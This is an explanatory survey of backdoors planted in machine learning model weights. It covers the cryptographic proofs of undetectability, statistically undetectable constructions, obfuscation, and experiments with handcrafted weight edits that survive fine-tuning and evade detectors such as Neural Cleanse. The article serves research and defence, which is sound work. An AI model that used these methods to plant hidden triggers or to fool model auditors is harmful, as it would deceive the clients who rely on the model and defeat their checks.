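# Handcrafted and Cryptographically Undetectable Backdoors in Model Weights

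## Outsourced training and what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows its secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice, while the model behaves as its owner expects on everything else. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first precise definition of the idea and introduced it with the example of a bank. The bank wants a classifier that decides whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. It hires an outside company to train one, tests it on applications the company never saw, and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing the last few digits of the requested amount. It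 can then sell this as a "profile-cleaning" service, in which a customer pays to learn that they should request, say, $20,013 instead of $20,000 to get the loan.

Researchers have studied in two ways whether the bank could have found the backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. Security researchers, among them Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, have instead put backdoors into real networks to see which detectors find them.

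### Who trains the model, and what they can reach

Clients outsource training for different reasons, and the reason affects how much they can check afterwards. Some only rent computation. They supply the data and name the algorithm, and the provider runs it on bigger machines. Others also buy expertise and let the provider choose the algorithm and its settings. These clients have no fixed procedure to hold the provider to, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider this arrangement considerably harder to police. A client may also skip training and download a finished model. Anyone can publish one on the public repository Hugging Face, and Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the downloader sees nothing of how the maker trained it. The downloader has only the weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. Bogdanov,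 Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that only a few laboratories in the world train foundation models, the large general models that others adapt to their own tasks.

An outsider can plant a backdoor in a model's weights in several ways. The most familiar is poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data or changing some of its labels, so that ordinary training produces the backdoor. Whoever runs the training can also change the code, for instance by adding a malicious goal to the quantity that training minimises. A less obvious method is to tamper with the random numbers. Training normally starts from random weights, and some methods keep one layer random throughout. A provider who draws those numbers from a subtly different distribution can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored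 model. The provider can also edit the finished weights by hand, as Hong and colleagues did.

How an attacker installs a backdoor limits how well it can be hidden. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied the secret rule by which a model recognises a trigger, the change to an input that sets off the backdoor. The channels Kaneko lists for that rule include the labels, the randomness, the weights, training inputs optimised against it, a secret that arrives with the input at run time, and an outside service that the model consults. Kaneko proved that labels alone cannot install a rule that nobody else can work out. If training on labelled examples installs the rule, it also learns the rule, so a defender with as many such examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and recover it. A secret in the input cannot stay hidden either, since the defender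 can read it.

The theorem offers limited reassurance to a client who has never seen a triggered input and so has no labelled examples to learn from. Recovering the rule is also a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The theorem also doesn't cover the 2022 constructions, because they use the randomness and the weights.

The experimental work nonetheless began with poisoning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a user who sends a trainer the design of a network, receives weights, and accepts them only if they reach a target accuracy on held-out data, examples kept back from the trainer. They put small marks on some training images, gave those images false labels, and mixed them in with the rest. One network read more than 99% of marked handwritten digits as the next digit up, while its error on unmarked ones was 0.48%, against 0.50% for an honestly trained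 network. A traffic-sign detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, and its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the honestly trained detector's 90%. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office, on which they had stuck a yellow Post-it note.

### Why accuracy on held-out data reveals nothing

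Both networks passed the user's check because the held-out images carried no marks. More test data would not have helped much. Suppose that one loan application in a trillion contains the trigger by accident. A bank that tries a million test cases then has about a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a triggered one (10⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁶). For an even chance, it would need roughly 700 billion cases. Even if a triggered case did turn up among the million, it would add only one wrong answer to the many that any honestly trained classifier produces on that many cases.

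Accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, and the company's customers do not submit ordinary inputs. They submit triggered ones on purpose, every time.

A client who inspects the model's internals may do better. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit network that responded specifically to the mark, and groups of neurons in the sign detector that fired only when the sticker was present. Over the following years, attackers learned to suppress such traces and defenders looked for new ones. But a backdoor that evades existing detectors may not evade the next one. To claim more than that, an attacker needs a definition of "undetectable" that covers tests nobody has yet invented.

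### The definition

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparison with an honest procedure, which they call Train. Train receives labelled examples from the client's data distribution and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1, here approve or refuse. A second algorithm, Backdoor, receives the same kind of examples but returns two things, a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key bk. The last algorithm, Activate, uses the key to produce triggered inputs. Given an input x that the backdoor covers (for the bank, any application), it returns an x′ such that

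‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The new application must stay within a distance γ of the old one and yet receive the opposite answer.

Choudhary and colleagues explicitly describe undetectability as a guessing game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to make a model with the honest procedure or the backdoored one. The tester receives the model and must say which procedure made it. The tester may know how both procedures work, and only the coin toss and the attacker's secrets stay hidden.

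Coin-flipping wins this game half the time, so the score that matters is the distance from half. The distinguishing advantage is

|2 × Pr[tester is right] − 1|,

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a tester who never errs. Being right 56% of the time gives 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12. A detector that raises the alarm on 62 of 100 backdoored models, and also on 50 of 100 clean ones, has exactly that advantage, and few clients would pay for it. The absolute value is there because a tester who is wrong 56% of the time is just as informative: one simply reverses the verdict.

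Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which grows with the size of the problem. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A negligible advantage eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², and every other such fraction. Choudhary and colleagues require only that the advantage tend to zero, possibly slowly. Both definitions describe what happens as n grows, so neither by itself bounds the advantage for a particular network of a particular size.

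The restriction to efficient testers is usually necessary, since a tester with unlimited time could try every possible key. Bogdanov and colleagues, however, constructed backdoored networks whose weights have almost the same probability distribution as those of honest networks, so even unlimited computing power would not help a tester tell them apart.

Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable also depends on what counts as Train. A client who rents computation has specified the honest procedure, so the comparison is clear. For a downloaded model, there may be no known procedure to compare with. Choudhary and colleagues addressed this by taking an honest model, adding random noise too small to change any of its predictions, and treating the noisy copies as the clean population. Developers don't ordinarily produce models that way, but Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector has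 to pass any model that behaves cleanly, however it was made. That seems logically right, although a cautious client might be willing to reject some clean models.

Undetectability also depends on what the tester can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only queries the model can tell it from a clean one, and white-box undetectable if the same holds for tests that read all the weights. Here the terms describe the tester's access, though much of the security literature uses them for the attacker's. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, since anyone who has the weights can also run queries. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is also harder to achieve. An attacker can add an extra decision rule that a black-box tester will not see, but a white-box tester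 can inspect every number in the model, so all of them have to look like the result of honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved black-box undetectability for any model, using digital signatures, and white-box undetectability for certain networks with a layer of random features. They also define a much weaker kind of access, in which the tester learns only averages such as the expected error, as the bank in the example does.

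A backdoor can also be non-replicable, which means that seeing examples of its use does not help anyone else use it. An investigator who has a hundred applications before and after "cleaning", for instance, would be no better able to clean a new one. The formal definition compares an outsider who has the model and as many triggered inputs as they request with an outsider who has only the model. It requires that both have practically the same chance of producing a bad input they were not given. The definition uses a comparison because anyone can find bad inputs for many models, even those without a backdoor, so a requirement that outsiders find none would be impossible to meet.

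### One-way functions, signatures and hardness assumptions

The proofs use tools from cryptography, including one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The standard candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product.

The owner of a digital signature scheme can sign any message with a secret signing key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public verification key. Nobody without the signing key can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their own choosing. This resembles a non-replicable backdoor, in which the model can easily detect triggered inputs but an outsider cannot feasibly make them. Any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme.

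A hardness assumption is an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem. Proofs of undetectability show how to convert any efficient test for the backdoor into an efficient solution of the problem, so if the problem is hard, no such test exists. The black-box result of 2022 assumes only that one-way functions exist, which *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* still lists as "a major open question". The white-box results need more specific assumptions. One concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest step from one point to another in a lattice appears to be very hard.

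Assumptions of this kind can fail. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer post-quantum standards, which aim to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. But in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) pointed to a separate Anthropic result, an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles designed for the post-quantum era. That algorithm may or may not apply to the lattice problems behind the 2022 backdoor. If one of those problems did turn out to be easy, the proof that relies on it would no longer hold, but someone would still have to turn the new algorithm into a working test for the backdoor.

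### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Honestly trained models also have weaknesses, though nobody planted them. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model err. Gu and colleagues compared such inputs to bugs rather than backdoors. Anyone with access to the model can search for them.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish backdoors from ordinary adversarial examples in several ways. Producing a backdoored input requires the key. Backdoors can also exist where adversarial examples should not. Even if Train always produced perfectly robust classifiers, Backdoor could produce one that no efficient test could distinguish from them, yet which has a bad input close to every good one. No efficient test can therefore certify a delivered model as robust, because it would also have to pass the backdoored version. Proof that the provider ran the right algorithm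 does not rule out a backdoor if the provider picked the random numbers. Backdoors can also work with much smaller changes to the input. For an input with d coordinates, general geometric arguments place adversarial examples at a distance of about √d, while the backdoor needs only about d^ε for some small ε. With a million coordinates and ε = 0.1, these distances are 1,000 and roughly 4.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not examine whether an outsider, using ordinary search, could find bad inputs as good as the key holder's. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this with "backdoor strength". In their setting, a bad input is a pair of different inputs to which the model gives nearly identical outputs. The strength is the smallest gap between outputs that any efficient outsider can reach, divided by the largest gap the key holder ever has to accept. If it is above 1, the key holder can always reach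 a smaller gap than any efficient outsider can. For the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, they report a strength below 1 and credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. If the bank's classifier had a backdoor of that kind, an applicant with a copy of the weights could do better than the profile-cleaning service without paying for it.

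## Proofs that a backdoor can escape every efficient test

### A signature check beside the classifier

An attacker can add a backdoor to a finished classifier without knowing how it works. In the simple version that Goldwasser and colleagues start with, the attacker divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret random bit for each. A small circuit beside the classifier counts the non-negative coordinates in each group and checks whether the count's parity (odd or even) matches the secret bit. If all n groups match, the circuit overrides the classifier. Any given input matches by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make it match by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group.

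The weakness of this version is that the secret bits sit in the weights. Anyone who reads them there, or works them out from enough triggered inputs, can use the backdoor too. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replaced the odd-or-even check with a digital signature. They split each input into three pieces: a long part w, a single bit y, and a stretch σ with room for a signature. The backdoored classifier is

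h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To turn a refusal into an approval, the company sets y to 0, signs the rest of the application together with that bit, and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits.

In the proof of black-box undetectability, the clean and backdoored classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester without the signing key would have to forge a signature to see a difference. Reading the weights doesn't help the tester forge one, because they contain the public verification key but not the signing key.

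The proof of non-replicability takes one more step. Suppose an outsider studies many triggered inputs and then produces a new bad input. It can't contain a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so it must be an ordinary adversarial example. But the outsider could have found it without those triggered inputs, by generating their own pair of keys, putting their own verification key into the model, and making as many practice examples as they liked.

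Someone who reads the weights may still notice the verifier, because it is a block of computation unrelated to loans. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a verifier for one lattice-based signature scheme fits into a four-layer network with sine and threshold units, which would look less out of place. They could not prove that its weights would look like trained weights.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) put a signature verifier beside standard image classifiers and cut accuracy on one set of small photographs from 92.29% to 0.80% by hiding valid signatures in the pixels. The input has to be long enough to hold the signature. A 512-bit signature fitted into the small photographs, but a post-quantum one of about 19,000 bits did not, and a loan form with five fields would be too short for either. Extracting the longer signature from a larger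 image also took up to 25.8 times as long as running the smallest network. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only a model's answers, so it gives no protection against a client who measures how long the model takes to respond.

### Tampering with the random draw

To pass a white-box test, the attacker has to do without any extra circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues managed this for random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a classifier of the form

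sgn( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

Each gᵢ is a vector of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Both stay fixed during training, which fits only the output weights wᵢ. The quantity gᵢ·x + bᵢ is the phase of the cosine, measured in full cycles.

To plant the backdoor, the company changes only how it draws the gᵢ. It first picks a secret vector k, the backdoor key, and then draws the gᵢ so that every product gᵢ·k is extremely close to a half-integer such as 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2. Adding k to an input therefore shifts every phase by almost exactly a whole number of cycles plus a half. The whole cycles leave each cosine unchanged, and the extra half cycle reverses its sign.

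Take three features with phases 0.10, 0.37 and 0.80 and weights 1, 0.5 and 2. The sum is

1 × 0.809 + 0.5 × (−0.685) + 2 × 0.309 ≈ 1.08,

so the classifier answers +1. Suppose that adding the key shifts the phases by 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, to 0.60, 1.87 and 3.30. The sum becomes

1 × (−0.809) + 0.5 × 0.685 + 2 × (−0.309) ≈ −1.08,

and the answer is −1. In a real network the shifts miss the exact half-integers by a tiny amount, which matters only for inputs whose sum was already almost zero. Goldwasser and colleagues exclude those by assumption.

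The key can be small. For an input with d coordinates, it needs only d^(1/c) nonzero entries and has length 2d^(1/(2c)), where c is any fixed whole number. With a million coordinates and c = 3, the attacker changes 100 of them and moves the input a distance of 20. But the hidden pattern then exists only in those 100 coordinates, and the proof guarantees security only as that smaller number grows.

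Along the direction of k, the vectors gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are so close together that the overall bell shape survives, and in every other direction the vectors are perfectly ordinary. Telling them from honest draws is a form of the problem Continuous Learning With Errors. In that problem, a solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of normal draws and z is a number between 0 and 1. Either every z is pure chance, or every z is the fractional part of

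γ(y·s) + e,

where s is a secret direction, γ a large scaling factor and e a small random error. The solver must say which. If someone takes pairs of the second kind and keeps only those with z close to 1/2, the remaining vectors y form the pancakes that the backdoor needs.

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solver for this problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an efficient test for the backdoor would provide such a solver. Given a list of vectors of unknown origin, someone with the test could use the list as a hidden layer, fit the output weights in the normal way, and run the test on the resulting model to determine where the vectors came from. Since the honest and backdoored procedures are identical once the vectors are chosen, showing the client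 the training data and the random numbers used after that point does not reveal the backdoor.

However, a single triggered input reveals the key k to anyone who also has the original input. The company adds k to the original to make the triggered version, so subtracting the original gives k. The first customer of the profile-cleaning service could then use k to set up a competing service. An investigator with k could also prove that the backdoor exists by multiplying k with each gᵢ and getting a half-integer every time.

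Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The classifier averages the values max(0, gᵢ·x) and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. The company draws the gᵢ from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), a normal distribution with extra variance θ along a secret direction v that has few nonzero entries. Adding a multiple of v to the input spreads out the products gᵢ·x, which raises the average, so the backdoor can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse.

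Detecting this backdoor means solving the Sparse PCA problem, which is to distinguish pure random noise from noise with slightly more variance along one hidden direction that has few nonzero entries. Choudhary and colleagues later used the same problem to hide backdoors in trained image classifiers. The evidence that the problem is hard comes from the planted clique conjecture. It concerns a random graph in which each pair of n points is joined with probability one half. Someone then secretly picks a group of far fewer than √n points and joins all of its members to one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an untouched random graph. This conjecture is about typical random graphs, whereas an efficient test for the Fourier backdoor would have to solve lattice problems even in the hardest cases.

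### What the key is worth

The Fourier backdoor is the lattice-based one whose strength Bogdanov and colleagues put below 1. A rough calculation suggests that outsiders don't need the key. If an outsider adds a random step of length 1 to an input, each phase shifts by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one full cycle, so it is almost equally likely to land anywhere in the cycle. The sum of cosines is then about as likely to be negative as positive, and roughly half of all such steps flip the answer. An outsider who tries ten of them will almost certainly find one that works, and it will be a smaller change than the company's, because the key is at least twice as long.

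The key works on the first attempt and reverses the sum exactly, whereas a random step usually leaves the sum near zero. A bank that only approves or refuses needs only the sign of the sum. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a distance of √d for natural adversarial examples, but that figure is for classifiers in general, and this classifier is far more fragile.

The ReLU backdoor has a milder form of the same problem. With θ = 1 and an input of length 1 at right angles to v, adding 2v raises the expected average from 0.40 to 1.20, but a step of the same length in an ordinary direction already raises it to 0.89.

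Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor whose key is provably worth having, though it does something different. It doesn't flip labels. It makes distant inputs collide, so that the model gives almost the same output for both. The first layer of their network multiplies the input by a random matrix A, which turns n numbers into a much smaller number m, and training never changes it. The company picks a secret vector z with entries +1 and −1, then draws each row of A from the normal distribution on the condition that its product with z is nearly zero. For any input x,

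A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and the later layers receive practically the same numbers for x + z as for x.

This is hard to detect because honest matrices have such vectors too. There are 2ⁿ vectors with entries ±1. The product of one of them with a row of an honest matrix is typically about √n in size, and the chance that its size falls below κ√n is roughly κ. The chance for all m rows is about κᵐ, so about 2ⁿκᵐ vectors should pass. At least one should exist as long as κ is not much smaller than 2^(−n/m), which is about one thousandth when there are ten inputs for every output. Finding such a vector for a given matrix is hard, but the company avoids the search by drawing the matrix and the vector together.

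The draw is still slightly uneven, because matrices with many such vectors come up more often than they would in an honest draw. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the backdoored and honest distributions differ by at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound limits every tester's distinguishing advantage, even with unlimited computation, so undetectability needs no hardness assumption here.

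The bound is also nearly exact. A quick test by Bogdanov and colleagues sums the squares of all the entries of A and reaches an advantage of order √(m/n). The sum averages mn for an honest matrix and about m less for a backdoored one. If n is 100 times m, a normal approximation puts the advantage near 0.03, so the test is right 51.4% of the time. This is too unreliable to judge a single model, but an auditor with several thousand models from the same trainer, each with a freshly drawn first layer, could notice the difference. The Fourier backdoor, by contrast, leaves an efficient tester only a negligible advantage.

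The exclusivity of the key does depend on a hardness assumption. If an outsider could find two different inputs with nearly equal outputs, the difference between the inputs would be a nonzero vector that A sends almost to zero. Finding such a vector efficiently would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. If those problems are hard, the backdoor strength is at least of order 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by a factor for how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰, while √(nm) is only 1,000.

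To prove this, Bogdanov and colleagues impose three constraints on the network:

- The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix that compresses the input and stays frozen during training.
- The later layers may stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits. This excludes standard ReLU units and any later layer that compresses its input, and so most ordinary classifiers, which end in a handful of outputs.
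- The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values.

They tested the idea on a network that maps pictures of clothes to points in a space, with similar items close together. A backdoored picture of an ankle boot landed much nearer to the original picture than a different ankle boot did. They had to magnify z because a change of one brightness level per pixel is invisible, and a good network should treat two pictures that look identical as the same anyway. The first layer turned 784 numbers into 256. At those sizes the formula for the strength gives less than 1, leaving constants aside, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this network.

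A second experiment gave a much larger effect. With a single random layer that maps 100 numbers to 10, the planted vector produced an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03. But a matrix of that size with nothing planted in it is unlikely to have a vector whose output is so close to zero, so the statistical guarantee no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and think that any test able to exploit the difference may be too slow to run, but they leave that as an open question.

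They also suggest a benign use, in which a trainer could reveal z to prove that they made a model, since nobody else could have produced such a vector.

### Reaching general networks through obfuscation

The white-box constructions so far all need a random layer that training leaves unchanged. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs a scrambled version came from, provided the two are the same size and always give the same answers. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation and judged that it would not be enough by itself. Kalavasis and colleagues instead compared the backdoored network with an honest one that can be trained by any method but must also be obfuscated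 at the end. If one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that the 2022 constructions did not achieve. The paper also extended the attack to language models, whose text inputs have no last digits in which to hide a signal.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe such obfuscation as far from practical, and they object that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary training never produces. A client could refuse an obfuscated network. The theorem is more worrying for a client who has already agreed to one, for example because the provider wants to protect trade secrets.

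### The state of the assumptions

The signature backdoor has the safest foundation because it works with any secure signature scheme, so an attacker can replace one that fails. In their statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms in which they had found weaknesses, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the 512-bit signature that Ngo and colleagues used is among them. Dilithium, the longer signature in the same experiments, should be unaffected because it is the basis of a post-quantum standard from NIST, the US standards agency, whose post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics.

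Anthropic and OpenAI also say that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, which matter more for the Fourier backdoor. The *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes the main result as a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them efficient to use. The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. At the sizes in NIST's standards, the attack would still take vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible, although CIRG expects improvements soon.

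The Fourier backdoor and the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues rely on arbitrary lattices without that structure. Anthropic reported no better quantum or classical attack on these lattices, and CIRG considers its other results meaningful evidence that cryptography based on them is secure. The assumption behind both backdoors is therefore, if anything, somewhat better supported than before.

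These findings do not concern planted cliques, whose hardness the ReLU backdoor relies on, but that backdoor's guarantee was already weaker. Large cliques rarely occur by chance, so one can find a planted clique in quasi-polynomial time by checking every group of points slightly larger than the largest clique chance would produce. A proof based on planted cliques therefore cannot show that the Sparse PCA problem is any harder than that.

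## Experiments with backdoors written into trained networks

The white-box proofs so far cover obfuscated networks and networks with a random layer that training never changes. Most networks that clients buy or download are neither. In 2022, the year of the first proofs, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, wrote backdoors into ordinary trained networks by changing the weights directly. They proved nothing about detection, but wanted to know whether defences designed against poisoning would still work against an attacker who does not poison.

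### Connecting a trigger to spare neurons

A trained network usually has more neurons than its task needs. Image classifiers contain filters, small pattern detectors that the network slides across the picture. Hong and colleagues switched off filters one at a time, and for about 90% of them, accuracy fell by less than 5%. Some neurons also respond to patterns unrelated to the task, but this normally has little effect on the output.

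A handcrafted backdoor is a path of neurons from the trigger to the output. The attacker looks for neurons that the network can lose with little effect on its accuracy and that already react a little differently when the trigger is present. They change the weights leading into those neurons until the responses to clean and triggered images hardly overlap. They can also replace a filter with a copy of the trigger, because a filter responds most strongly to image patches that resemble it. After doing this layer by layer, they strengthen the connection from the last neurons on the path to the class they want. On clean images, the neurons on the path barely activate and the network works as before.

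Hong and colleagues tested handcrafted backdoors on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and faces of public figures (PubFigs). They used one fully connected network and three convolutional ones. The attack success rate was at least 96% in every case, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points. The attacker doesn't need the training data, only a few similar images to identify which neurons matter. On CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for a success rate of 100%, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 altered training images to do about as well. Inserting the backdoor took a few minutes for the smaller networks and an hour for the face recogniser.

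### What survives fine-tuning and pruning

A client who suspects a backdoor can fine-tune the model, training it further on clean data to try to overwrite the malicious weights. But training changes a weight only if the weight affects the output on the training examples. If a neuron is inactive on clean images, its incoming weights don't change. Hong and colleagues designed their backdoors with this in mind. They also tested fine-pruning, a defense that first removes the filters that clean images barely activate and then fine-tunes the rest.

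| Defence and images | Success of poisoned backdoors afterwards | Success of handcrafted backdoors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 | 82–96% | 88–95% |
| Fine-tuning, other images | 91–100% | 95–100% |
| Fine-pruning, SVHN | 69–80% | 89–96% |
| Fine-pruning, CIFAR-10 | 93–98% | 81–90% |

Handcrafted backdoors survived fine-tuning better than poisoned ones in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one. Fine-pruning gave mixed results, and on CIFAR-10 it weakened all four handcrafted backdoors more than their poisoned counterparts. Handcrafting therefore does not always make a backdoor harder to remove, though an attack that works 81% of the time would still be good enough for most attackers.

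Enough retraining removes any backdoor that exists only in the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a separate test in which a handcrafted backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered images. The researchers then reset all the weights and trained the network on faces instead, and the trigger had no more effect than on a network that never had a backdoor. However, a client who has the resources to do this could have trained the model in the first place.

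Hong and colleagues could also configure their attack to evade Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector. For each class, the detector searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign nearly every image to that class, and it flags the network if some class needs an unusually small change. In some configurations of the attack, it flagged the backdoored digit networks only 10% of the time, or never. The researchers chose those configurations to violate the detector's assumptions, so the figures apply to an attacker who knows which detector the client will run.

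In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) reduced the path to one neuron in each layer before the output and used no sample images. Their edit takes less than a second. Across ten combinations of dataset and architecture, it succeeded on every triggered image and lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Cao and colleagues call their backdoor "provably undetectable", but in a narrower sense than the cryptographers do. They compare the backdoored network with a copy with the path removed. If none of the defender's images activates the path, the two networks give the same answers, and those answers change in the same way when the images change slightly. A defence that uses only this information cannot tell the networks apart. The proof does not cover a defender who reads the weights, and such a defender might find this backdoor easily because, after the edit,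 each neuron in the middle of the path takes input from exactly one neuron in the previous layer, which would be odd in a network straight from training.

### One network or a whole distribution

Hong and colleagues concluded that no defence can stop every backdoor, but that for any single backdoored network there is some defence that detects it. The second claim is compatible with the 2022 proofs of undetectable backdoors, because it allows the defence to be chosen after the network is fixed, while the proofs concern tests chosen before the network is.

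Suppose the bank's classifier contains the Fourier backdoor with key k. A short program that contains k can detect the backdoor by checking for half-integers, and will almost never flag an honestly trained network. So a detector for this network exists, as Hong and colleagues say, but only the company knows k. In the proofs, the tester must choose a test before the attacker draws a random key. A program that contains one key fails against nearly all other keys, and there are far too many keys to try one by one.

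No hardness assumption protects handcrafted backdoors, so a defender who studies the method may well find a test that catches many of them at once, at least until attackers change the method. Hong and colleagues compare this to malicious code in compiled software, where scanners detect known tricks but cannot detect every new one. They expect neither side to win, and suggest that trainers prove how they trained a model rather than rely on detection. An attacker could avoid having to keep changing methods only with a proof of undetectability that covers ordinary trained networks.

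### Hiding the edit in noise

Choudhary and colleagues set out to provide that proof for pretrained image classifiers. They leave most of the network alone. That part turns a picture into a list of d numbers, its features. The attack edits only the last layers, which turn features into a class. Each edited neuron has d incoming weights w, and the attacker replaces them with

w + η + ξs.

Here η is normal noise with variance τ² in each coordinate, and s is a secret direction with k nonzero entries. All the edited neurons in a layer share s, but the random number ξ, which has variance σ², differs from neuron to neuron. Before editing any weights, the attacker searches for a trigger, a faint change that shifts the features of different pictures in a similar way, and derives the first layer's s from that shift. In an edited layer, a shift of size β along s changes a neuron's input by about βξ.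 In the final layer, the attacker gives the largest ξ to the class they want.

The clean population consists of noised copies made without the term ξs. Telling these clean models from the backdoored ones is exactly the Sparse PCA problem with extra variance θ = σ²/τ². If that problem is hard and θ is small enough, the distinguishing advantage of every efficient test tends to zero as d grows.

The table gives the attack success rate on three architectures, with the loss of clean accuracy in brackets. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic sign images, and a Vision Transformer is an image classifier with the same basic architecture as modern language models.

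| Images | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% (6.1 points) | 93.5% (8.5 points) | 99.6% (0.2 points) |
| SVHN | 75.5% (5.9 points) | 80.4% (9.1 points) | 95.5% (1.4 points) |
| GTSRB | 75.0% (7.9 points) | 60.8% (7.0 points) | 70.8% (0.4 points) |

These losses cover a slightly wider range than the 1.5 to 8.5 points in the paper's own summary.

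Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors on ten backdoored and ten noised clean models of each kind, and the average advantage was 0.12. In total, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean ones. FeatureRE, which looks for triggers among the features, flagged almost all of the small convolutional networks and none of the others, whether or not they had a backdoor. Only UNICORN, which searches both images and features, seemed to detect some of the backdoors, flagging 28 backdoored models and 15 clean ones.

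Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training does not naturally produce the noised models. Choudhary and colleagues' defence of the comparison depends on the noise leaving the network's function unchanged. In their experiments, the noised copies agreed with the originals on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, and their accuracies differed by at most 0.24 points.

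These figures support the defence, but they also show that the backdoored models often lose far more accuracy than the noised ones. On CIFAR-10, the noised ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a tester who flags every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and flag almost none of the noised ones, for an advantage of about 0.94. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and the bank runs it anyway.

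This does not contradict the theorem, which requires θ to be small compared with k√(log d / t), where t is the number of edited neurons. For ResNet-18, with d = 512, k = 22 and t = 10, that expression is about 17. The values that Choudhary and colleagues report for this network correspond to a θ of roughly 9,000 to 26,000. They point out that the ratio of θ to k does not grow with d across their three architectures, which they consider compatible with the condition for very large networks, but the theorem does not cover the networks they tested.

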